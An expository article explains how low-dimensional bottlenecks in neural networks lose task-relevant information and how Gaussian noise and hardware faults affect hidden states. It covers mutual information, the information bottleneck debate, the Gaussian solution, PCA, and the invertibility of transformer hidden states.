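# Information loss in low-dimensional bottlenecks and robustness to noise in hidden states

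## Hidden states, bottlenecks and noise

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a series of intermediate lists of numbers, called hidden states. In current language models, each hidden state usually contains thousands of numbers. A bottleneck is a point in the series where everything that follows depends on only a few numbers, however many the network computed just before. Researchers study how much information about the input those few numbers retain, and how the output changes when random noise disturbs the state. The two problems are geometrically related, because noise can change a decision only along the directions the decision depends on.

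In this example, a small network controls a robot in a corridor with one door, either on the robot's left or on its right. The network encodes the camera image into 512 numbers, computes 2 numbers from those, and uses these 2 numbers to select an action, either turning left or turning right.

### States, layers and readouts

Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of learned weights (a matrix) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The image layers output 512 numbers, which together are the hidden state, written h. The hidden state is a vector, a point in a space of d = 512 dimensions, and each number is one coordinate.

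The network reduces the 512 numbers to 2 with a linear projection, which uses only a matrix: z = Wh, where W has 2 rows and 512 columns. Each of the two results is a weighted sum of all 512 coordinates, so each row of W defines a direction in the space, and the result measures how far the state extends along it. A readout maps a hidden state or bottleneck to an output. In the robot's network, the readout computes one score from the two numbers, and the robot turns right if the score exceeds a threshold. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold.

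If two images produce hidden states that differ only along directions that W maps to zero, W gives the same two numbers for both images, and the robot takes the same action. These directions form the null space of W. A matrix with two independent rows and 512 columns has a null space of 512 − 2 = 510 dimensions. The robot's readout merges its two numbers into a single score, so changes along one more dimension, 511 in total, do not affect the decision. These dimensions are combinations of coordinates, so all 512 coordinates may still carry some weight in the score.

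Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, the vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. The stream has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, which is still few compared with the number of neurons that communicate through it. Elhage and colleagues infer that the stream must carry information in superposition, meaning that it holds more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite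 perpendicular.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the readout that follows the model's last layer. The model first applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and then multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a final function converts the logits into probabilities. The readout produces far more than two numbers, but the model resembles the robot when it must answer a question with "yes" or "no", because which answer scores higher depends on one direction in the normalised state, given by the difference between the two answers' rows in the matrix.

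### Designed and effective bottlenecks

The robot's network has a bottleneck by design, a layer two numbers wide that everything must pass through. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026) uses a closely related design for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. An encoder computes D features, typically 256. A matrix B projects them to k numbers, for instance 4, and only those reach the network's two "heads", one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The columns of B are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length one), so the projection scales all the retained directions equally. Todorov and Sabatelli draw B at random before training and never change it. The projection discards the other 252 directions, but the encoder trains with it in place and can learn to put what the task needs into the four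 that get through.

An effective bottleneck occurs when the state is wide but the readout depends on only a few of its directions. The yes-or-no question is an example. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed an image to models that accept both pictures and text, asked whether it contained a certain object, and requested a one-word reply. They compared the residual stream, the top two logits (for "yes" and "no") and the reply itself, which can carry at most one bit. Effective bottlenecks can also occur between layers. *Talking Heads* describes language models that write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, where later layers read them. One such subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices of wide models both mostly involve a small fraction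 of the available dimensions.

A designed bottleneck removes whatever lies in its null space, so the rest of the network cannot use it. An effective bottleneck leaves that information in the hidden state, where another layer may use it or the answer to another question may depend on it. For example, the same final state that scores "yes" above "no" also yields a score for every other word. An effective bottleneck therefore exists only relative to a particular decision and range of inputs, and researchers have to measure it, whereas a designed one is visible in the network's architecture.

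A component can also be narrow without being a bottleneck. Attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's in a transformer, often work in only 64 or 128 dimensions each. A single head is not a bottleneck for the model because information can also travel through the other heads and through the stream itself, which bypasses all the heads.

### Measuring information in bits

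Counting coordinates says little about how much the two numbers reveal about the door. For that the field uses the measure that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, devised for telegraphs and telephones. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values and p(x) is the probability of each. If the door is equally likely to be on either side, the entropy is 1 bit. If it is on the left nine times in ten, there is less to find out, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

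Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a second quantity Y removes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Let X be the side of the door, with equal odds, and Y the robot's action, and suppose the robot turns the wrong way once in 100 trials, equally often for either door. It is tempting to say that the action carries 0.99 bits. Shannon worked through the same numbers for a noisy telegraph line and explained why that is too generous: an observer who sees only the output does not know which cases are the wrong ones. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) = 0.081 bits, so the action carries 0.919. A robot that errs half the time is right in 50 trials out of 100 and carries 0 bits.

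Under this formula, a robot that always turns the wrong way still carries the full bit, since anyone who knows it does this can infer where the door is. Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could recover, not whether the network acts sensibly on it.

Task-relevant information is the mutual information between a representation and the quantity the task depends on, here the side of the door. The 512 numbers may also encode the colour of the walls, and a bottleneck that drops the colour loses information, but none that is relevant to the task. Later layers cannot recover what the bottleneck drops from its output alone, a rule called the data processing inequality.

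### Noise and its two scales

Most experiments disturb the hidden state with isotropic Gaussian noise. The experimenter adds to each coordinate an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise is called isotropic because its standard deviation is σ in every direction. Noise can also vary more in some directions than in others. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares isotropic noise with noise that follows the pattern in which a layer's values shift when the input changes, keeping the average variance per coordinate equal.

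If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, each coordinate adds σ² on average to the squared length of the noise vector. The squared length therefore averages dσ² over d coordinates, and the length is about σ√d. *Experiments with Random Projection* (Dasgupta, 2013) explains that in a wide state nearly all draws land in a thin shell at that distance from the centre, although the probability density is highest at the centre. This happens because the space has much more volume further out. For 512 coordinates, the bounds in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) place the average length between 22.60σ and 22.63σ. With σ = 0.1, a typical coordinate moves by about 0.1, while the state as a whole moves by about 2.26.

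Whether 2.26 is a lot depends on how long the state was. This gives the second scale, the relative noise amplitude α, which is the length of the noise vector divided by the length of the state:

α ≈ σ√d / ‖h‖.

If the robot's state has length 20, then σ = 0.1 gives α = 0.11, a mild disturbance. In a network of the same width whose states have length 2, the same σ gives α = 1.13, so the noise is longer than the state. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports noise as α, in models with widths from 1,536 to 5,280. There, α = 4 means that the noise vector is four times as long as the state.

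Some papers divide σ by the root mean square (RMS) of the state's coordinates, which is the state's length divided by √d. This gives the same scale, since α ≈ σ / RMS(h). The papers differ in how often they measure the RMS. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) rescales the noise for each token separately. *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan, 2026) uses one σ per model, 0.175 times the median RMS across layers, so a layer or token with an unusually long state receives noise below 0.175 of its own RMS.

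The same σ can disrupt one model far more than another. In calibration runs for *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues added noise at every layer while a model processed one of two sentences, then asked an easy question about the content. The largest σ that left accuracy at 95% or above was 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, a 67-fold gap. Width cannot explain this gap, because the length of the noise vector grows only with the square root of the width d, so one model would have to be about 4,500 times as wide as the other. Most of the gap must come from the typical size of the activations in each model and the way later layers respond to a disturbance.

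Relative scaling does not make models fully comparable either. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) scales noise to the norm of the residual stream, and attributes the weaker robustness of two model families to their larger norms, which result in more noise in absolute terms. Those families also differ from the rest in structure and training, so this is only one possible explanation. Width also affects the comparison. At a fixed α and state norm, a wider state spreads the noise over more directions, so each direction receives less.

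### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise in this literature is deliberate. Olszowiec and colleagues inject it to see whether a model recovers, and Khalid and colleagues inject it to make a model write more varied stories for children's reading tests.

Engineers also add noise during training as a regulariser, which discourages a network from relying on fragile details. The best-known kind is dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero and scales up the rest. Gaussian noise can also act as a regulariser, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reviews its use in preparing networks for imprecise hardware.

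Some noise is unintended. Computers store numbers with limited precision. The two common 16-bit formats both round 1.00012 to exactly 1, an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). A server that batches users' requests may change the order of additions with the batch size, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting small drifts spread through the layers until the same request can produce different words. Analog chips, which save energy by computing inside the memory, disturb the matrix multiplications directly. Feng, Ye and colleagues simulate this in *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) with a noise model they fitted to measurements on real chips.

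Radiation, unstable voltage or ageing parts can cause a bit flip, such as a stored 0 becoming a 1. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) warns that the effects of a single flip can spread undetected through a computation and change a model's prediction. According to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), a flip can also produce an infinite value or an invalid number. Gaussian noise changes every coordinate slightly, so it is a poor model of a fault that corrupts one number and leaves those around it unchanged. Findings about Gaussian noise therefore don't carry over to bit flips without a separate test.

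### Four questions about a hidden state

Claims that a network "has" some piece of information can mean four different things, and none of them guarantees the next.

The hidden state contains information about the side of the door if the mutual information between the two is above zero, however that information is encoded. Suppose two coordinates have the same sign when the door is on the left and opposite signs when it is on the right, with all four combinations equally common. Together the coordinates contain the full bit, but either one alone contains none of it, and a threshold on a weighted sum of the two is right in at most three cases out of four.

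To test whether information can be read from a hidden state, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from that state while the network stays frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which can use only weighted sums. If a probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple. A more complex probe may compute features that the network never uses, according to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

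Even if a linear probe on the robot's 512 numbers finds the door every time, the robot may not use that information, because the probe may be reading a direction in the null space of W, which cannot affect the action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that a state can encode information that later computation never accesses, such as leftovers from earlier steps. To show that the information is used, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by shifting the state along the probe's direction and checking whether the action changes.

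The robot may use the right direction in its hidden state and still decide by so thin a margin that a little noise sends it the wrong way. A wider margin can protect the decision, as can a readout direction along which little of the noise falls. Later layers can also protect it if they barely respond to small changes around a state, a pattern researchers call an activation plateau.

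## How information is lost when a hidden state is compressed

A bottleneck can keep or lose information about the task, but it cannot add any. In the robot's network, the side of the door (Y) affects the camera image (X), the image determines the 512-number hidden state (h), and the state determines the two numbers that the projection computes (z). Each quantity in the chain Y → X → h → z depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Whenever that is true, the data processing inequality holds:

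I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X).

The loss at the bottleneck is I(Y; h) − I(Y; z) = I(Y; h | z), the information about the door that the full state adds to the two numbers. This quantity is never negative, which proves the inequality. When it is zero, the two numbers keep all of the state's information about the door, and statisticians call z sufficient for Y. The full state is itself always sufficient, so sufficiency does not imply compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) therefore also defines a minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

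A sufficient bottleneck can be very narrow. If a door can be on the left or the right, the bottleneck needs to carry only one number, the probability that the door is on the right given h. A network that computes this number exactly can discard everything else in the hidden state without losing any information about which side the door is on.

The inequality applies to each layer, so a deeper layer never holds more information about the label than the layer it reads from. It may still hold the information in a more usable form. For example, if two coordinates encode the door by whether their signs agree, a later layer can multiply them, and a linear probe that failed on the earlier layer will succeed on the later one. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the residual streams of all tokens together. A single token's vector can still gain information with depth, because attention heads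 copy information into it from other tokens.

### What a projection merges

A smaller example shows the loss directly. Suppose the hidden state has three coordinates and the bottleneck is one number, z = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃. Let h₃ be 1 if the door is on the right and 0 if it is on the left, and let h₂ be 1 for blue walls and 0 for white ones. Four states occur, all equally often:

| Door | Walls | Hidden state | z |
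|---|---|---|---|
| right | white | (3, 0, 1) | 5 |
| right | blue | (1, 1, 1) | 5 |
| left | white | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| left | blue | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |

The two states with the door on the right differ by (2, −1, 0), as do the two with the door on the left. The projection maps this difference to 2 − 2 = 0, so it merges each pair, and nothing computed from z can tell the two states in a pair apart. The hidden state holds 2 bits, one for the door and one for the walls. The bottleneck keeps only the door bit, which is enough for the task that depends on the door but no help with the one that depends on the walls.

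The null space here has two dimensions and includes (0, 1, −1), a direction that changes h₃. The door can still be recovered from z as long as no two inputs with different doors differ only within the null space. If the state (3, 1, 0) also occurred, with the door on the left, it would also give z = 5, and the robot could no longer be sure of the door. How much information a projection loses therefore depends on both the weights and which states occur.

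### Why the number of coordinates is a poor measure

If the weight on h₂ changes from 2 to 2.001, the four values of z become 5, 5.001, 2 and 2.001. They are all different, so z alone holds the full 2 bits, including the colour of the walls.

For any finite set of distinct hidden states, almost every choice of weights gives each state its own value of z, so one exact real number is enough to identify the input. A nonlinear encoder can also interleave the digits of several numbers into one, storing 0.12, 0.34 and 0.56 as 0.135246.

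If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between input and hidden state is typically infinite. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a theorem by Amjad and Geiger that proves this, under mild conditions, for almost all weights in networks with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions. If the inputs are a finite dataset of n equally likely examples, the information is log₂ n bits in every layer of such a network, regardless of training. Information about the label also stays at I(X; Y), which cannot exceed the label's entropy. Some activation functions merge inputs. For example, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) maps all negative values to zero, so the result does not carry over to it unchanged.

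The next layer cannot reliably distinguish two values of z that differ by 0.001 if it receives z with an error of 0.01. Mutual information is therefore a useful measure of a bottleneck only if the analyst specifies how much noise z carries or how many digits of it the hardware stores.

### The dispute over measuring information in networks

This problem was central to a dispute about how networks learn. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained a small network to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. Its activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. They divided each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and used the binned values to estimate how much information each layer held about the input and about the label. Both estimates rose early in training. The information about the input then fell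 for most of the remaining training, which they called compression. They argued that compression explains why trained networks do well on new data, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with tanh but found no compression when they switched the hidden layers to ReLU. They explained the difference with a model that has a single hidden neuron. Training increases the weights, and large weights push nearly all of tanh's outputs close to −1 or 1. These outputs fall into the two end bins, so the estimate drops to about 1 bit even though the exact outputs still differ. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over each neuron's input rather than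 its output, compression disappeared from most layers. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's number format, the estimate for most layers stayed at 12 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 4,096, throughout training.

Their experiments did not support the other two claims either. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness. They also compressed while overfitting a reduced training set, and linear networks did well on new data without compressing. The experiments did support a narrower version of the idea. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network lost information about the irrelevant inputs, but it did so while learning the relevant ones, and its total information about the input kept rising.

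Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron while the network ran. Later layers therefore received the noisy values, and the mutual information was finite and depended on the weights. Small amounts of noise did little harm. A network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST averaged 50 errors without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1 and 2,200 with σ = 0.5.

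In a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, the hidden states' information about the input fell during training. Goldfeld and colleagues attributed the fall to clustering, in which hidden states of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them indistinguishable. Their simplest example is a single neuron with four possible inputs, three in one class and one in the other. The neuron carries 2 bits of information about the input while all four outputs remain distinct despite the noise, but only 0.81 bits once the three outputs from the same class have merged. In a noiseless network, the true mutual information cannot fall in this way, but hidden states still cluster, and binned estimates of the mutual information track that clustering.

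Saxe and colleagues attribute compression mainly to activation functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh, but Goldfeld and colleagues also produced it in a linear network and in a small example with a variant of ReLU. Both groups doubt that compression causes good performance on new data. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights of the tanh network, compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

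Later results are mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists one study that found no compression with ReLU on MNIST and another that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image network. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite values by using neurons that output only 0 or 1. The estimates still need a lot of data, because an estimate from N test inputs cannot exceed log₂ N bits. They calculate that 10,000 images are enough only for a layer of about ten binary neurons, which invalidates several earlier analyses of wider layers.

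Within that limit, they trained 375 networks. In most experiments, a layer finished with at least 25% less information about the input than it had at its peak. The rank correlation between the remaining information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 in one group of networks, where smaller codes went with higher accuracy, to +0.86 in another, where they went with lower accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a code can shrink by losing either irrelevant information or information the task needs. This explanation also fits the robot, whose code could lose the colour of the walls or the door.

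Some current work instead gets finite values by assumption. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, study a network of 500 units that feeds a ten-number bottleneck. They compare how well the bottleneck's activity and the individual units predict the bottleneck's next state, computing mutual information as if the variables were Gaussian. This in effect treats whatever a linear fit leaves unexplained as noise.

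### What a noisy coordinate can carry

Once the noise is specified, the limit on a coordinate is simple. Suppose a coordinate's value varies across inputs with variance S, and Gaussian noise of variance σ² disturbs it before anything reads it. The coordinate then carries at most

½ log₂(1 + S/σ²) bits,

and it reaches this capacity when the signal is itself normally distributed. The result goes back to Shannon's 1948 paper. S/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 15, the signal's standard deviation is 3.9 times that of the noise, and the capacity is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits.

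If the noise is independent across coordinates, their capacities add, so two coordinates, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, can carry up to 4 bits. One coordinate would need a ratio of 255 to carry 4 bits, which means cutting its noise variance to a seventeenth. Adding coordinates is therefore a much easier way to gain capacity than reducing noise, provided they carry different signals. If two coordinates carry the same signal, averaging them only doubles the ratio to 30, and together they carry up to 2.48 bits.

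The formula also shows why it matters whether the noise is real. Saxe and colleagues describe a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Dividing the first weight by some number and multiplying the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged. If the hidden value starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, dividing the first weight by √15 lowers the ratio to 1 and the capacity from 2 bits to 0.5. The rescaled network is more fragile if noise really enters at the hidden value, but if an analyst only assumed the noise to calculate the capacity, two networks that behave identically receive different scores.

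Copies are inefficient, but some redundancy helps when noise enters at many layers. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, analyse dropout that erases a fraction D of the neurons at each layer. A code with no redundancy loses that fraction of its remaining information at each layer, so (1 − D)^N of the original capacity C is left after N layers. With D = 0.2 and five layers, 33% remains. With enough redundancy, each layer can recover the erased information before the next layer erases more, so C(1 − D), or 80% of capacity in this example, can pass through any number of layers. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the redundant code stores 20% less information from the start. Marshall and Kirchner also trained an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, with dropout and found that its information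 did not decay exponentially with depth.

### A ten-class label in one or two coordinates

Fano's inequality converts missing bits into errors. Suppose a decoder guesses which of M classes an input belongs to from the bottleneck z, and is wrong with probability p. Then

H(Y | z) ≤ H_b(p) + p log₂(M − 1),

where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The right-hand side counts what someone holding the guess would still need to learn the class: whether the guess is wrong and, if it is, which of the other M − 1 classes is correct. A bottleneck that leaves a lot of uncertainty therefore forces a high error rate on every possible decoder.

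With ten equally likely classes, a label contains log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information. One coordinate with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 can carry at most 2 bits, so at least 1.32 bits of uncertainty about the label remain. Setting H_b(p) + 3.17p equal to 1.32 gives p ≈ 0.19, so no readout can have an error rate below about 19%. Two such coordinates can carry up to 4 bits, which is more than the label contains, so this lower bound on the error rate falls to zero.

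If the noise variance then grows fivefold, the ratio falls from 15 to 3 and each coordinate carries ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Two coordinates now carry 2 bits in total, so the floor is 19% again. For this task, the extra noise does as much harm as removing one of the two coordinates. A single coordinate at the higher noise level could not get below 42%.

These floors are optimistic because capacity assumes an ideal signal, and approaching it without errors requires spreading a message over many uses of the channel, whereas a network gives each image only one z. If one coordinate holds the ten classes as evenly spaced values at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, a decoder that picks the nearest value is wrong 45% of the time. With two coordinates, ten points on a triangular grid, in rows of three, four and three, can keep the error rate below 4% without exceeding that ratio on either coordinate.

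Nothnagel and Geiger trained several networks on MNIST, one of which had a last hidden layer of ten binary neurons, which could hold up to 10 bits. After training, the layer held slightly more than 3.32 bits about the input, close to the minimum needed to distinguish ten classes. This indicates that nearly all images had collapsed onto ten patterns, one for each digit. The network's accuracy was 96.8%.

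### The information bottleneck objective

Capacity limits what a bottleneck can hold but does not determine what it should hold. In 1999 Tishby and colleagues proposed a criterion, the information bottleneck, which applies to a hidden state as follows: among all possibly random mappings from h to z, choose the one that minimises

I(h; z) − β I(z; Y).

The first term is the number of bits z carries about the state, and the second is the number it carries about the task, weighted by β. Dividing by −β gives an equivalent objective to maximise, I(z; Y) − (1/β) I(h; z). The compression penalty is now 1/β, so another bit about the state is worth keeping only if it brings at least 1/β bits about the task. At a penalty of 1 or more, an empty z is optimal, because by the data processing inequality a bit about the state never brings more than one bit about the task. Notation varies, and *On the Information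 Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) uses β for the penalty itself.

Zaidi and colleagues also treat the simplest continuous case, in which the state is a single number equal to the task variable plus Gaussian noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, the state holds 2 bits about the task. The best description with R bits about the state keeps

2 − ½ log₂(1 + 15 · 2^(−2R))

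of them, which is 0.88 for R = 1, 1.52 for R = 2 and 1.96 for R = 4. Because noise is mixed into the state, much of a detailed description goes to recording the noise. The description must be noisy as well, since an exact copy of a continuous state would have infinite size.

### The exact solution for Gaussian variables

The information bottleneck problem has no known exact solution for most distributions, so researchers train networks on approximations such as the variational information bottleneck. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solves it exactly when the state h and the task variable are jointly Gaussian. The best bottleneck is then a linear projection plus noise, z = Ah + ξ, where ξ has variance 1 in every direction.

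The rows of A are left eigenvectors v of the matrix Σ_{h|Y} Σ_h⁻¹, where Σ_h is the covariance of the state and Σ_{h|Y} is the covariance that remains once the task variable Y is known. Each eigenvalue λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the variance along its direction that Y does not explain. Y explains 90% of the variance along a direction with λ = 0.1 and none of it along a direction with λ = 1.

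A direction enters the projection when β exceeds 1/(1 − λ), or equivalently when the penalty falls below 1 − λ, the share that the task variable does explain. Its row in A then has length

√[(β(1 − λ) − 1) / (λr)],

where v has length one and r is the variance of the state along v. This length is zero at the moment of entry and grows as the penalty falls further, so the number of dimensions jumps while the information changes smoothly.

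Chechik and colleagues plot a case with four directions whose eigenvalues are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These directions enter at penalties of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their formulas give the following amounts:

| Compression penalty 1/β | Directions in use | Bits about the state | Bits about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.81 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5.73 | 2.19 |
| approaching 0 | 4 | unlimited | 2.49 |

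Keeping the first 1.58 bits about the state preserves 1.16 bits about the task. Going from 2.81 to 5.73 bits about the state is a step nearly twice as large, but it adds only 0.54 bits about the task. A bottleneck with a fixed width of two matches the best possible one until the latter starts using a third direction, and from then on it keeps less information about the task. Even with very little noise, it cannot keep more than 2.16 of the 2.49 bits available. Half the directions carry 87% of the relevant information because the eigenvalues are so unequal, whereas they would carry only 50% if all four eigenvalues were equal.

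The order in which directions enter the representation is fairly robust to the choice of dependence measure. When Ngampruetikorn and Schwab replaced mutual information with two other measures in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023), the directions entered at the same critical values of the trade-off parameter. Outside the Gaussian case, *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) shows that each transition adds the nonlinear feature on which input and label are most strongly correlated after accounting for earlier features.

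### Why principal component analysis can keep the wrong directions

The most common way to compress a set of hidden states is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. PCA uses only the covariance of the states, not Y.

Suppose the robot's state has two independent coordinates. One tracks the brightness of the walls and has variance 100. The other tracks the door's horizontal position and has variance 1, with λ = 0.1. If the state is reduced to one dimension, PCA keeps the brightness coordinate, which has 99% of the variance and no information about the door. The Gaussian information bottleneck keeps the door coordinate, which has 1% of the variance but up to ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits of information about the door's position.

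PCA's choice also depends on the units. Multiplying the door coordinate by 20 raises its variance to 400, and PCA then keeps it. The eigenvalue λ stays at 0.1 because rescaling does not change the share of the variance that the task explains, so the bottleneck's choice stays the same.

The two methods rank directions identically when the task variable is the whole state plus noise of variance σ² in every direction. A direction in which the state has variance s then has λ = σ²/(s + σ²), so the directions with the largest variance have the smallest λ and enter first. PCA is therefore a sensible choice for preserving the whole state against uniform noise. But when the task is a particular decision, such as left or right, a projection can retain nearly all of the variance and still lose all of the relevant information.

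## How much one vector can hold and what it cannot express

A projection can discard what a task needs, but the hidden state before the projection usually still identifies the whole input. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. With probability one, the map from prompts to final vectors at the last token is injective, meaning that different prompts give different vectors. In exact arithmetic, a few thousand numbers are therefore enough to identify any prompt the model can accept.

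### Why different prompts give different states

The proof starts with two fixed prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final vector when the network's weights are θ, and let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The two prompts collide exactly when the weights make D zero. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, so D is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. To show that D is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. They switch off the rest of the network if the prompts differ in their last token, so that the final vector is just that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens,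 the researchers set one attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position.

Random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in a given set with no volume. This probability stays zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step is also an analytic map that only stretches or bends the space of weights, except on a set with no volume, so the weights still have a continuous distribution afterward. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result also holds for all pairs of those prompts at once.

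The theorem assumes exact numbers and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU or rounding. Two tokens with identical embeddings would also collide. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

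### Why a unique state can be hard to read

The same group built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from hidden states. It needs the vector at every position, not only the last. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model's vector matches the observed one. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

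With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this search needs at most about a million checks for a 20-token prompt. An exhaustive search using only the last vector would have to consider about 10⁹⁴ complete prompts. The theorem guarantees that only one of them matches but gives no fast way to find it, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave that problem open.

Even with the vectors at all positions, recovering the text depends on the algorithm. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used gradient descent to adjust a trial embedding until it reproduced the observed vector, and only then looked for a matching token nearby. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly when they checked up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, which took about 15 seconds per token. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, they recovered 97.5%, at about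 28 seconds per token. Most of their failures were common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout the search, made no errors on a comparable set and took 0.65 seconds per token.

A linear probe cannot search at all, so it can fail on a state that identifies the prompt perfectly.

Uniqueness does not guarantee tolerance of noise either, because the theorem sets no minimum distance between states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair among the 100,000 prompts was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last layer. SIPIT is certain to work if the error at each position is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. If the closest pair is a guide, the error must be shorter than 0.0005 after the first layer. Isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64σ,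 so σ would have to stay below about 0.000008. After the last layer, σ could reach about 0.005. SIPIT may still work above these levels, because little of a random noise vector points toward the neighbouring state.

Rounding the models' weights to four bits produced no collisions, but this is little evidence of robustness to noise in the state. Rounding changes the map from prompts to states once, for all prompts, whereas noise moves the same prompt's state differently each time.

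### Storing a long text in one input vector

Injectivity concerns the states a model computes from text. An experimenter can also choose a vector freely and see how much text the model can reproduce from it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and put one trainable vector in front of a text, where a token embedding would go. They trained a separate vector for each text by gradient descent until the model predicted the text. The entire network acts as the decoder.

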